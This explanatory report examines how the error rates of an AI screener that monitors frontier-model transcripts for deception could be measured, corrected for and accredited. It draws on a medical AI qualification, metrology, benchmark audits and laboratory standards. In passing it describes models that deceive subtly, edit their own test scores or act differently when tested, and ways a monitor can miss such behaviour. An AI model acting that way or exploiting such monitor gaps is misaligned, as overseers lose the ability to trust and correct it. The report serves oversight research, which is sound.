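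A more directly relevant document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is still in draft. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, the second part of TS 22440 will give guidance on using AI to "design, develop and verify safety-related functions". Verification is the relevant use here, because the screener checks a system and doesn't build one. Specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing the series together. Charrier reports that the draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. If the final version keeps that appendix, industry will have guidance written for such tools and won't have to fit them into IEC 61508's classes T1 to T3.

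The UK's nuclear regulator, the ONR, commissioned *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) from the safety consultancy Adelard. The report, dated March 4, gives the consultants' views and is not ONR policy. It mentions that language models could generate safety cases for nuclear sites, and it expresses particular concern about models that write and test software. Adelard expects off-the-shelf products to contain more and more code written by language models. A nuclear operator could therefore depend on AI-generated code, and perhaps AI-generated tests, without having chosen to use AI.

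Adelard notes that many proposed uses of AI are in design and maintenance, where checking the output may be more feasible than during operation. For most of the report, it assumes that a model stops learning before deployment. If the model kept learning, someone would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour is safe, which Adelard thinks is probably infeasible in most cases.

### Medicine: what the regulators approved

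Metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH, formerly called NASH) is a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. Drug trials assess it from liver biopsies, which a pathologist scores for fat (0 to 3), inflammation (0 to 3), swollen or "ballooned" cells (0 to 2) and scarring (0 to 4). Pathologists often disagree, so trials commonly use two, with a third to settle differences.

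AIM-NASH, made by the Boston company PathAI, produces the same four scores from a scanned slide. Some of its neural networks label features in the image pixel by pixel, and others convert the resulting map into scores. PathAI applied for European qualification in June 2023, and the responsible committee granted it on February 27, 2025. The committee can now accept evidence from the tool as scientifically valid when it assesses new MASH treatments, as the VPH Institute's *EMA qualifies first artificial intelligence tool to diagnose inflammatory liver disease* explains. The FDA (2025) qualified the tool on December 8, 2025, and called it the first AI drug development tool to qualify. Any company developing a MASH drug can now use it in trials and cite the results to the FDA, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA backs first AI tool for use in trials, targeting MASH*.

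The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) limits the tool, AIM-NASH, to helping a single central pathologist score biopsies in phase 2 and phase 3 trials, both to select patients and to judge results. The pathologist must check the sample, look for anything unusual, and accept or reject each score. The slide images must come from an Aperio AT2 scanner.

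The agency describes AIM-NASH as a supplement to the pathologist, not a substitute, but also notes that one pathologist using the tool will replace a panel of three. The tool therefore removes human work, and the agency had to decide whether one pathologist with the tool was as good as the panel.

### The validation study

The main study used 1,501 biopsies from three drug trials. Pairs of expert pathologists supplied the reference scores, with a third breaking ties. Eight pathologists scored the slides without the tool, with at least three scoring each slide, and six scored them with it. The reference scores came from people rather than the tool, but they were not independent of the company, because PathAI recruited from pathologists who already did contract work for it.

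PathAI measured agreement with the reference by weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{d_o}{d_e}$$

Here $d_o$ is the average gap in points between two readings of the same slide, and $d_e$ is the average gap expected by chance. If two readers differ by 0.4 points on average and chance would produce a gap of 1 point, weighted kappa is 0.6.

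To pass, the pathologists with the tool could score at most 0.1 lower than the pathologists without it, even at the unfavourable end of the 95% confidence interval. They passed on all four features:

| Feature | Pathologists alone | Pathologists with AIM-NASH | AIM-NASH alone | Gain from adding the tool (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.674 | 0.677 | 0.675 | 0.003 (−0.026 to 0.038) |
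| Inflammation | 0.297 | 0.419 | 0.416 | 0.123 (0.069 to 0.173) |
| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.563 | 0.562 | 0.150 (0.104 to 0.194) |
| Scarring | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.636 | 0.008 (−0.026 to 0.039) |

AIM-NASH clearly helped with inflammation and ballooning, the two features pathologists find hardest to score consistently, but an agreement of 0.419 is still modest. The tool qualified because it did at least as well as individual pathologists, whose own agreement on inflammation was low.

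PathAI also tested consistency. When it ran the tool five times on the same images, the scores were identical. When it scanned the same slides on three different days with one scanner, the scores agreed 93% to 96% of the time, depending on the feature. With scans from three sites, agreement fell to between 85% and 91%, and only ballooning clearly beat the 85% target. Pairs of pathologists agreed much less often, on 45% to 70% of slides.

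A slightly different image of the same tissue can therefore change the score. A comparable test for the screener would change details that shouldn't matter, such as names, dates or formatting, and count how many verdicts change.

### How much the pathologist's review adds

Both regulators emphasize that a person stays in charge, and the FDA describes pathologists as fully responsible for the final interpretation. In practice, the pathologist's review changes few scores. The tool's score for a feature stands if the pathologist's score is within one point of it, and the slide goes to a second pathologist only if the two scores differ by two points. In the validation study, the pathologists differed from the tool by one point in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature, and by two points in fewer than 2%.

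The table shows that AIM-NASH alone did almost as well as AIM-NASH with a pathologist on three of the four features, and on scarring the pathologist improved kappa by only 0.017. The pathologist can still reject a bad sample or notice another disease, which the kappa figures may not capture. But the case for trusting the scores themselves depends mainly on the tests of the tool.

A one-point difference in scoring can affect the outcome of a trial. In a trial of the drug pegbelfermin, a patient could count as a success if their scarring improved by one stage and the disease did not worsen. The trial showed a statistically significant benefit with scores from AIM-NASH alone, but not with the pathologist's scores. The European Medicines Agency concluded from several such comparisons that the tool makes results clearer without introducing bias. The agency may be right, but a significant result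 does not by itself show which scores were correct.

### Known weaknesses and the locked version

Kappa doesn't show whether errors lean in one direction, so the agency also asked for separate figures on how often the tool found a condition and how often it correctly ruled it out. For moderate to advanced scarring (stages 2 and 3), pathologists using the tool were 9.3 percentage points better at finding it than pathologists alone, but 8.6 points worse at ruling it out. A trial that uses AIM-NASH may therefore admit more patients whose scarring the reference panel would have put outside that range. The agency left open whether this pattern was due to chance or a lasting property of the tool.

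There was also little evidence for mild disease. Fewer than 1% of the biopsies had no scarring, because trials mostly enrol sicker patients. The tool missed the margin in a comparison outside the main test, which measured how well readers separated little or no scarring from the later stages. Its kappa was 0.042 lower than that of pathologists alone, and the interval extended to −0.129. The agency still accepted the tool, and PathAI agreed to collect more mild cases and track how often pathologists disagree with the scores.

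The European decision covers only the locked version, so PathAI may not train the tool further and keep the qualification. A major change, such as adding a substantial amount of training data, might require requalification. Europe has no procedure for approving smaller updates to a qualified tool, so each drug company that uses AIM-NASH has to document any changes in its own application. PathAI had already made several changes that it classified as low-risk, some after tests on a limited number of slides, and the agency agreed with that classification. A low-risk classification would be harder to defend for changes to a language model.

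Two proposals from 2025 cover more than this one tool. In January, the FDA published draft guidance on how to judge whether an AI model is credible enough for a particular use in a drug application. The FDA would expect more evidence when a decision depends heavily on the model or when a wrong decision would do serious harm. In July, the European Commission published a draft of Annex 22 to its drug manufacturing rules. It would bar generative models from critical manufacturing tasks and allow them elsewhere only if qualified staff take responsibility for the output. Both were consultation drafts and may since have been revised.

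### Why the biopsy tool was easier to qualify

AIM-NASH does one job, and it outputs four numbers on scales that pathologists had used for years. Researchers had already measured how much pathologists disagree, so PathAI knew what it had to match. The screener has no comparable scale for deception, and most developers probably don't know how often their human readers miss it.

AIM-NASH's inputs are also easier to control than transcripts, which can contain almost anything. It receives slides with standard stains, scanned on one model of scanner. PathAI also owns its model and can keep it unchanged, whereas a developer that uses a vendor's language model depends on the vendor to do that.

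Useful test cases were also much easier to find. Almost every biopsy provides a score on all four features, so 1,501 slides contain a lot of information. Dangerous transcripts may be so rare that a random sample of the same size would contain only a handful. AIM-NASH similarly had few cases of mild scarring, and its results there were among its weakest.

Errors also have different consequences. A trial compares groups of patients, so random scoring errors tend to hide a drug's effect and are unlikely to create a false one. The screener supports the claim that no transcript contains dangerous behaviour, so a single miss can make that claim false.

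Finally, a pathologist still looks at every slide, while nobody reads the 9,850 transcripts that the screener passes. If three people currently read each transcript, the AIM-NASH decisions offer some support for replacing two of them with a well-tested screener, but much less for replacing all three. To replace all three, the developer would need a study like PathAI's that measures how many dangerous transcripts the screener misses, since no reader would be left to catch them.

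## How can an AI reviewer's errors be measured and corrected for?

PathAI could show how well its biopsy tool worked because it had 1,501 slides with reference scores. A developer that wants similar figures for the transcript screener can use methods from metrology, the science of measurement. Metrologists estimate how wrong an instrument tends to be, correct its readings and state how much uncertainty remains.

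The screener's errors are described by two numbers that need to be read together. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous transcripts that it flags, so if it flags 90 of 100, its sensitivity is 90% and its miss rate is 10%. Specificity is the share of harmless transcripts that it passes, so if it passes 98 of 100, its specificity is 98%.

### The screener as a measuring instrument

Suppose a technician puts a 100-gram reference weight on a laboratory balance and the balance reads 100.2 grams. This calibrates the balance at that point, so the technician can subtract 0.2 grams from similar readings. The correction may not hold for a five-kilogram load or in a much warmer room. Accordingly, the glossary of the laboratory accreditor IAS (2022) describes calibration as an operation under specified conditions.

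Each of the main ideas in metrology has a rough counterpart for the screener:

| Term | For a balance | For the screener |
|---|---|---|
| Reference material | A weight of known mass | A reference set of transcripts that people labelled without the screener |
| Calibration | Comparing readings with reference weights | Comparing verdicts with the labels, to find sensitivity and specificity |
| Measurement uncertainty | "100.0 grams, give or take 0.1" | A range for the number of dangerous transcripts |
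| Traceability | A chain of calibrations from the balance to a national standard | Records that link the reported number to the reference set, and the labels to the people and definitions behind them |
| Drift check | Weighing the same reference weight every morning | Rerunning the same reference transcripts with every batch |

A screener built on a fixed language model doesn't change, but the transcripts it receives can, and rerunning old reference transcripts won't reveal that. The developer should therefore also track the share of transcripts that the screener flags. If that share rises from, say, 1.5% to 4%, either the tested model is behaving worse or the screener is flagging more harmless behaviour, and someone has to read transcripts to find out which.

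Traceability is the hardest of these ideas to transfer. *GMP 13* (2019), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the standard definition, in which a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations" relates the result to a reference and each calibration contributes to the uncertainty. Quality Digest points out that the definition doesn't specify where the chain should end. For mass or length, it usually ends at a national institute such as NIST, which supplies calibrations and standard reference materials. Deception has no national standard, so the screener's chain ends with the people who labelled the reference transcripts and the definition they used.

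NIST also warns that quoting one of its test numbers doesn't show that someone else's measurement is traceable. Developers of AI tools could make the same mistake with benchmarks. A good score on a well-known set of chat transcripts doesn't make the screener's results on agent logs traceable to that set.

JCGM (2012), the international vocabulary of metrology, defines a unit as a quantity with which people can compare others of the same kind and express the ratio as a number. There is no unit of deception, and a screener's verdicts, "flag" and "pass", are only categories. JCGM (2023), a draft of the next edition, devotes a chapter to such "nominal properties". The *number* of dangerous transcripts is an ordinary quantity, however, so a developer can correct the screener's total without being able to correct its individual verdicts. For example, the developer might learn that the screener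 probably missed 11 dangerous transcripts without learning which 11.

### Testing with planted faults

The simplest test is to give the screener transcripts known to be dangerous and count how many it catches. Real ones are rare, so the developer has to make most of them, for example by inserting a dangerous action into a harmless transcript.

Suppose the screener misses a share $m$ of dangerous transcripts, and missing one doesn't make it more likely to miss another. The chance that it catches all of $n$ planted transcripts is then $(1-m)^n$. The developer wants a perfect score to be convincing, so it chooses $n$ large enough that a screener with miss rate $m$ would get a perfect score only 5% of the time:

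$$(1-m)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-m)}$$

For a miss rate of 1%, $n$ is 298.07, so the screener has to catch 299 in a row. For small miss rates, $n$ is roughly $3/m$. The developer can also allow one miss if it decides to do so beforehand, but the test then has to be longer:

| Claim at 95% confidence | Transcripts needed with no misses | Transcripts needed if one miss is allowed |
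|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Miss rate below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Miss rate below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Miss rate below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Under the draft requirements, the screener must have 95% sensitivity on each listed behaviour. With ten behaviours, the developer needs 590 planted transcripts, which would take one person about 100 hours to read at ten minutes each. Showing a miss rate below 0.1% for each behaviour would take 29,950 transcripts and about 5,000 hours, three times as long as reading the original 10,000 transcripts. The developer could reuse the planted transcripts for later models, but few developers will attempt such a large test.

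A screener that only just meets the target will almost always fail the test. One with a miss rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of catching all 299, and even one with a miss rate of 0.1% has only a 74% chance. A developer whose screener fails may be tempted to adjust the prompt and try again. If 14 prompts each have a true miss rate of 1% and their results are independent, there is about an even chance that at least one will catch all 299. After a failure, the developer needs fresh transcripts and has to restart the count from zero.

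The 299 transcripts also have to be independent tests. If someone writes ten scenarios and has a program produce 30 versions of each, the screener may catch or miss all 30 versions of a scenario together. The developer then has evidence about ten scenarios and can't use the formula as if it had 300 independent tests.

Even a perfect score supports only a modest claim. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 transcripts are dangerous and the screener's miss rate is just under 1%. The chance that it misses at least one of them is about 18%, so a safety case that says no transcript contains dangerous behaviour would be wrong nearly one time in five.

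Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion about software in general. They asked how much an observer should believe after a program has run for $t_0$ hours without failing. If the observer had no opinion beforehand, the probability that it runs for another $t$ hours without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

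Software that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has only a 50:50 chance of running another 1,000 without one. Showing that airliner software meets a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would take about a billion hours of testing, unless the observer already had strong reasons to trust the software.

If every miss rate is considered equally likely before testing, a screener that has caught $n$ out of $n$ planted dangerous transcripts has a probability of $(n+1)/(n+k+1)$ of catching all of the next $k$. After 299 catches with no misses, it has a 94% chance of catching all of the next 20 and a 50% chance of catching all of the next 299. Both figures assume that the next transcripts resemble the planted ones.

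### Why planted faults may be easier to catch

Littlewood and Strigini insist that test cases be statistically representative of real use. Planted faults probably aren't, because developers plant the kinds of deception that people already know about. The screener's prompt very likely describes the same kinds.

Real faults have also survived earlier checks. Littlewood and Strigini describe a program as starting with faults of different sizes, where larger faults cause failures more often and so tend to be found first in testing. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. An engineer who planted obvious faults in those systems would have learned little about how well tests find that third. Similarly, a frontier model's developer will usually have noticed its blatant misbehaviour during training and tried to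 remove it, so any dangerous behaviour that remains is likely to be subtle or rare.

The measured miss rate can depend heavily on the mix of easy and hard cases. Suppose the screener misses 0.1% of blatant cases and 20% of subtle ones. If all 299 planted transcripts are blatant, the screener has a 74% chance of a perfect score, which the developer will use to claim a miss rate below 1%. If half of the real cases are subtle, the true miss rate is about 10%.

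Sheshadri and colleagues found that auditing agents' success depended heavily on whether the researchers had planted the hidden behaviour with descriptive documents or with example conversations. Nobody knows which method produces models that resemble a naturally misaligned one, and testing more planted cases would not answer that.

A developer can still make the test harder. It can start from real incidents, insert subtle misbehaviour into the new model's own transcripts, and use authors who haven't seen the screener's prompt. It should avoid having the screener's own model write the cases, since a model may be best at recognizing the kinds of deception it can think of. Human readers who don't know which transcripts contain planted faults can show how difficult each one is. The developer should then report sensitivity separately for easy and hard cases. A single average mostly reflects how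 many easy cases somebody decided to include. (A screener may also behave differently if it recognizes a planted transcript as a test, which is a separate problem.)

### Correcting the number of flagged transcripts

Sensitivity and specificity also allow a developer to estimate how many transcripts are really dangerous. Let $\theta$ be the true share of dangerous transcripts. The screener flags most of these, plus some harmless ones, so the share it flags is

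$$p = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity})$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction, which epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator after the two researchers who published it in 1978:

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose the screener has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, and it flags 300 of the 10,000 transcripts. Then $\theta$ is $0.01/0.88$, or about 1.14%, so about 114 of the transcripts are dangerous. The screener caught about 102 of them and missed about 11. The other flags, about 198, were false alarms.

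This estimate depends heavily on specificity. At a specificity of 0.99, the estimate rises to 225 dangerous transcripts. At 0.97, it falls to zero, because false alarms alone would account for all 300 flags. At 0.96, it is −116, which is impossible and suggests that the specificity figure is wrong for these transcripts. When dangerous transcripts are rare, a small error in the false alarm rate can affect the estimate more than anything else does.

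The developer can avoid this problem because its staff read every flagged transcript, which takes about 50 hours for 300 transcripts. If they confirm that 102 are dangerous, the estimate no longer depends on the screener's specificity. Dividing 102 by the sensitivity of 0.90 gives a total of about 113 dangerous transcripts, so the screener missed about 11. The full correction is mainly useful when nobody checks the flags, as in large automated evaluations.

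If a developer hopes to show that its model did nothing dangerous, its staff will probably read the flagged transcripts and confirm none as dangerous. The estimate of missed dangerous transcripts is then zero, but the screener may still have missed some. A screener with 90% sensitivity would miss a single dangerous transcript 10% of the time, and would miss two out of two 1% of the time. The developer can therefore rule out two or more at 95% confidence, but not one. With 60% sensitivity, it couldn't rule out three.

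Again, that reasoning holds only if the screener's misses are independent. If five transcripts contain the same unfamiliar trick, the screener may well miss all five, so the probability of finding none is much higher than calculated.

### How much uncertainty remains

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction to language models that grade other models' answers as correct or incorrect. In that research, sensitivity usually refers to correct answers, the reverse of the screener's case, but the formula is the same. In one of the paper's examples, the judge recognizes 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. A model that is right 30% of the time then appears to be right 48% of the time, while one that is right 90% of the time appears to be right 84% of the time.

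They simulated this judge 10,000 times for each of 21 levels of accuracy, with 1,000 answers to grade and 200 reference answers. Intervals based on the raw scores almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few levels. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time, as they should.

The corrected intervals include uncertainty about the judge as well as about the sample. In the screener's terms, the variance of the estimate is approximately

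$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2\,q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2\,q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

Here $q_1$ is sensitivity, $q_0$ is specificity, $n$ is the number of screened transcripts, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of dangerous and harmless reference transcripts. $J$, known as Youden's index, is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for one that guesses at random.

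If the developer measured the screener's sensitivity on 200 dangerous reference transcripts and its specificity on 500 harmless ones, the 95% interval around the estimate of 114 would run from 0 to about 257. A small-sample adjustment that Lee and colleagues recommend would lower the upper end to about 240. More than 90% of the variance would come from the harmless transcripts. Using 5,000 of them would narrow the interval to between 56 and 172, but labelling them would take over 800 hours.

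Lee and colleagues also give a rule for dividing the labelling work, which for these figures suggests about 14 harmless references for every dangerous one. That ratio is sensible for estimating a rate but wrong for showing that the screener misses very little, which requires hundreds of dangerous references. A developer therefore has to decide which claim the safety case will make before building the reference set.

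A developer could also ignore the screener and have people read a random sample. Lee and colleagues compared this approach with correcting an AI judge's results, using the same number of human labels for each. On Chatbot Arena, a benchmark in which users choose the better of two answers, the human labels alone gave a more precise estimate than any of the seven corrected judges. On an easier benchmark, the corrected judge did better.

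By their formula, a judge that is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers must be right more than 85% of the time to be worth using, even when half the answers are correct. If only 1% of transcripts are dangerous, it must be right just over 99% of the time. Most screeners would therefore estimate the rate of rare dangerous behaviour less accurately than human review of a random sample the same size as the reference set. Screeners are better for finding individual cases, since a random sample of 500 would contain only about six of the 114.

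Another correction, called prediction-powered inference, compares the screener's flags with human labels on a random sample of the real transcripts. It doesn't use sensitivity or specificity. The developer subtracts the true rate in the sample from the screener's flag rate there, then subtracts that difference from the flag rate for all transcripts. Suppose the screener flags 3% overall. In a sample of 500, it flags 15 while people find 6 dangerous transcripts, so its flag rate is 1.8 percentage points too high. The corrected rate is 1.2%, or 120 transcripts.

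*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is right on average for a sample of any size. Researchers already use the method for simpler tools. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) uses it to correct for a program that sometimes extracts the wrong answer from a model's text.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't remove the difficulty with rare cases. For the screener's figures and a sample of 500, the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* gives a margin of error of about 130 transcripts either way, compared with about 93 when using only the human labels from the same sample. A refined version, PPI++, can give the tool's verdicts less weight when they add mostly noise.

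These methods estimate the uncertainty of a rate. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) instead uses conformal prediction to put an interval around each score. This technique uses the size of past errors to choose intervals that should contain the human score about 90% of the time. If the screener rated danger from 1 to 5, the developer could send transcripts with wide intervals to human readers. But the 90% is an average over all transcripts. If nearly all of them are harmless, the intervals could miss the human score for every dangerous one and still meet the target.

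### When the reference set doesn't match the real transcripts

A reference set for the screener will usually contain a much higher share of dangerous transcripts than real use does, because the developer needs enough of them to measure sensitivity. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction stays unbiased despite this difference, as long as the tool's error rate on dangerous transcripts is the same in the reference set as in real use, and likewise for safe transcripts.

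Prediction-powered inference needs a reference set drawn at random from the transcripts to which the developer will apply the result. Otherwise, its estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose half of the reference transcripts are dangerous, while the screener's sensitivity and specificity are still 0.90 and 0.98. The screener flags 46% of the reference set, so it seems to flag 4 percentage points too few. Adding those 4 points to the 3% flag rate on the real transcripts gives 7%, or 700 dangerous transcripts out of 10,000, when there are about 114.

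The Rogan–Gladen correction fails for a different reason. A judge's sensitivity and specificity may change when the tested model changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured this with two judges that graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On mathematics questions, the judge Gemma 4 31B had a Youden's index of 0.64 for one model and 0.67 for the other, so using one set of reference answers for both would probably have been acceptable. On biology questions, its index was 0.18 for Gemma 3 and 0.53 for Qwen. The other judge, Mistral Large, had indices of 0.09 and 0.38.

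A judge with a Youden's index of 0.09 performs only slightly better than chance. The correction divides by that index, so it multiplies any mismatch between the reference answers and the real ones by about 11. In one biology comparison, Fiedler used shared reference answers and got a high-confidence result that the better model was worse. In a simulation where the judge's Youden's index was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the uncorrected one.

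Fiedler recommends measuring the index separately for each model and reporting the difference with an interval. If the interval excludes zero, the models shouldn't share reference answers. Even if it includes zero, sharing may still be wrong, because a small set of reference answers can't reveal a moderate difference. Sharing therefore saves much less work, since the developer has to label cases for every new model to find out whether it needed to.

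The same problem would affect the screener whenever the developer applies it to a new frontier model. Suppose the screener had 90% sensitivity on the old model's transcripts, but only 60% on the new model's because the new model deceives people more subtly. Staff read the flagged transcripts and confirm that 102 are dangerous. Using the old 90% figure, the developer estimates that the screener missed 11 dangerous transcripts, when it actually missed about 68.

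Reading a random sample of the passed transcripts doesn't require assuming that planted transcripts resemble real ones, but it is a weak test. If staff read 299 of the 9,700 passes and find nothing, they can use the formula for planted faults to claim that fewer than 1% of the passes are dangerous. That could still be up to 97 transcripts. The developer needs both kinds of test, because planted transcripts can support a strong claim about known kinds of danger, and a random sample can reveal an unexpected kind if it is common enough.

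### When the reference labels are wrong

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, their 2011 look back at an earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini noted that faster computers had made very long tests feasible. The main doubt was therefore now about other things, such as whether people could trust the test equipment and the "oracle", the source of the correct answers. Recent audits of AI benchmarks suggest that this doubt is justified.

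SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. A model changes the code, and the change passes or fails the problem's tests. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and discarding the faulty ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review, of 138 problems that an OpenAI model didn't consistently solve. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

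The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required details the problem didn't specify. One test checked for a function called "get_annotation", but the problem description didn't mention that name, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems, so the models had evidently seen those problems in training. A screener's developer should likewise keep its reference transcripts private, because a screener trained on them may recognize a transcript and recall its label, which would make its sensitivity look higher than it is.

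OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated those tasks, and a researcher, who made the final decisions, judged 200 to be broken. Engineers also reviewed the 286 tasks, five to each task, and judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

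This audit resembles the transcript screener in two ways. People examined only the tasks the filter had flagged, so nobody knows how many of the other 445 are broken. The agents also found at most 80% as many faults as the engineers. The largest gap was in tests that let incomplete solutions pass, the worst kind of fault to overlook in safety evidence. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

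Mathematics benchmarks have similar flaws, even though their answers should be easier to check. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organization Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the June 12 update, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems by correcting 135 and removing 12.

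Correcting errors in FrontierMath's problems raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. A flawed reference set may therefore be good enough for comparing models, but not for a safety case, which depends on the miss rate itself.

Wrong labels can make the screener look better or worse than it is. Suppose 3 of 299 "dangerous" reference transcripts are really harmless. A perfect screener would pass those three, but they would be counted as misses and it would fail the test. Such labeling errors are easy to discover, because the developer will look into every apparent miss.

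The opposite mistake, where labellers miss dangerous transcripts, is harder to notice. Suppose a collection of real transcripts contains 100 dangerous ones, but labellers find only 80. The screener catches 76 of those 80, so its measured sensitivity is 95%. If it catches only 2 of the 20 they missed, its true sensitivity is 78%. People and language models may well overlook the same things, such as a lie that requires specialist knowledge to detect.

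Checking only the cases where the screener disagrees with the label makes this worse. The developer then corrects labels that counted against the screener but leaves the cases where the screener and the people were both wrong, so measured sensitivity can only rise. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified had a similar gap. It covered only problems that a model often failed, so it was much less likely to reveal tests that accepted bad solutions than tests that rejected good ones. The developer should therefore have fresh readers recheck a random sample of the cases where the label and the verdict agree, especially those where both are "harmless".

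Label errors also limit what the developer can claim, however many transcripts it uses. If labellers overlook 5% of dangerous transcripts, and the screener tends to overlook the same ones, then the developer can conclude from 2,995 catches in a row only that the screener rarely misses dangerous transcripts that labellers can recognise, not that its overall miss rate is below 0.1%.

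## Could laboratories that use AI assessors be accredited?

A developer that tests its own screener has an interest in reporting a low miss rate, and readers of the safety case can't easily tell how carefully it ran the test. Anyone who buys a measurement has a similar problem. A water company can't check for itself whether a laboratory measured the lead in a sample correctly, so it looks for an accredited laboratory, meaning one that an authoritative body has formally recognized as competent to carry out specified tests.

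A laboratory that uses a language model could probably gain accreditation for a narrow, well-defined test. But the AI field mostly lacks what makes accreditation useful in other fields, such as agreed definitions and regular comparisons between laboratories.

### Competence, test by test

A laboratory's accreditation covers only the tests listed in its scope, so accreditation to test for lead doesn't extend to arsenic. Assessors from the accreditation body read the laboratory's records, question the staff and watch them work, then return at intervals. They don't recheck the results that customers receive. They apply ISO/IEC 17025, which is a standard for competence, as LIMSWiki's *ISO/IEC 17025* explains, and a competent laboratory can still get an individual measurement wrong.

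Tool qualification covers one tool in one use, while accreditation covers the organization that uses the tool. ISO/IEC 17025 is open to in-house laboratories, so a screening laboratory could be a department of the frontier developer as well as a separate company. Its accreditation might cover detecting a fixed list of behaviours in English conversations of up to 20,000 words.

### How ISO/IEC 17025 would apply to the screener

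ISO/IEC 17025 has separate requirements for people and equipment. A laboratory must train its staff and authorize them for specific activities, under a clause that European Accreditation (2023) cites in its guidance on laboratories' opinions. It must test its equipment before use. The screener does a human reader's job but would count as equipment for accreditation, so the laboratory would validate it and authorize a person to report its results.

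*Method validation* means showing that a test method works for its intended use. A laboratory that follows a published standard method only has to show that it can carry out the method. No standard method exists for finding deception in transcripts, so a screening laboratory would have to validate its own, including the prompt and the procedure for reading flagged transcripts. Like TQL-5 in aviation, the accreditation standard sets no error rate, so the laboratory and its customer have to decide what miss rate to accept.

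UKAS's *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment* (2025), a bulletin from the United Kingdom's national accreditation body, adapts existing requirements to AI tools. The rules for equipment apply especially well. If an AI system gives questionable results, the laboratory should take it out of service until somebody has corrected and retested it. It should also work out which earlier results the fault affected, and notify clients and recall work where necessary. If the screener turned out to have been passing transcripts in which a model edited its own test scores, the laboratory would have to recheck every report that relied on that version. AI developers often fix a tool without rechecking the earlier results it affected.

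*Uncertainty* is harder to transfer to single verdicts, so the laboratory would report the screener's sensitivity and specificity instead.

*Ensuring the validity of results* means continuing to check after validation. Laboratories test reference materials among the customers' samples, repeat some tests and compare their results with those of other laboratories. UKAS wants records that make trends in an AI system's output detectable. A screening laboratory could plant 20 transcripts in every batch and plot how many the screener catches. The chart may show a slow decline long before any single batch looks alarming.

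The rules on *control of data and software* could be a serious obstacle for laboratories that rent a model. UKAS expects a laboratory to authorize, document and validate changes to an AI system before making them, and to ensure that an outside provider meets the same requirements. The laboratory can do neither if the vendor replaces the model without telling it. Confidentiality is another difficulty, because the laboratory would have to send transcripts of an unreleased model to the vendor's computers.

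*Impartiality* usually concerns money and pressure from customers. A laboratory might have to rent its screener from the developer whose model it is testing, which would give that developer control of the instrument. UKAS also lists over-reliance on AI output under impartiality, which is sensible because a reader who always agrees with the screener has stopped exercising judgment.

European Accreditation says a laboratory must also normally use the latest valid version of a test method, with a transition period when a new version replaces the old one. This rule would cover a published list of dangerous behaviours but not the language model, which the laboratory should keep until it has validated a replacement.

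### Where accreditors draw the line

In March 2026, UKAS and DAkkS, the British and German accreditation bodies, published joint guidance titled *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment*. It adds no requirements, but restates that laboratories and certifiers must notify their accreditation body when they introduce AI into their processes. The notice must describe the system, including the data or knowledge used to train it, and where and how heavily the laboratory relies on it. A laboratory that pays for access to a frontier model could describe the model's training data only vaguely.

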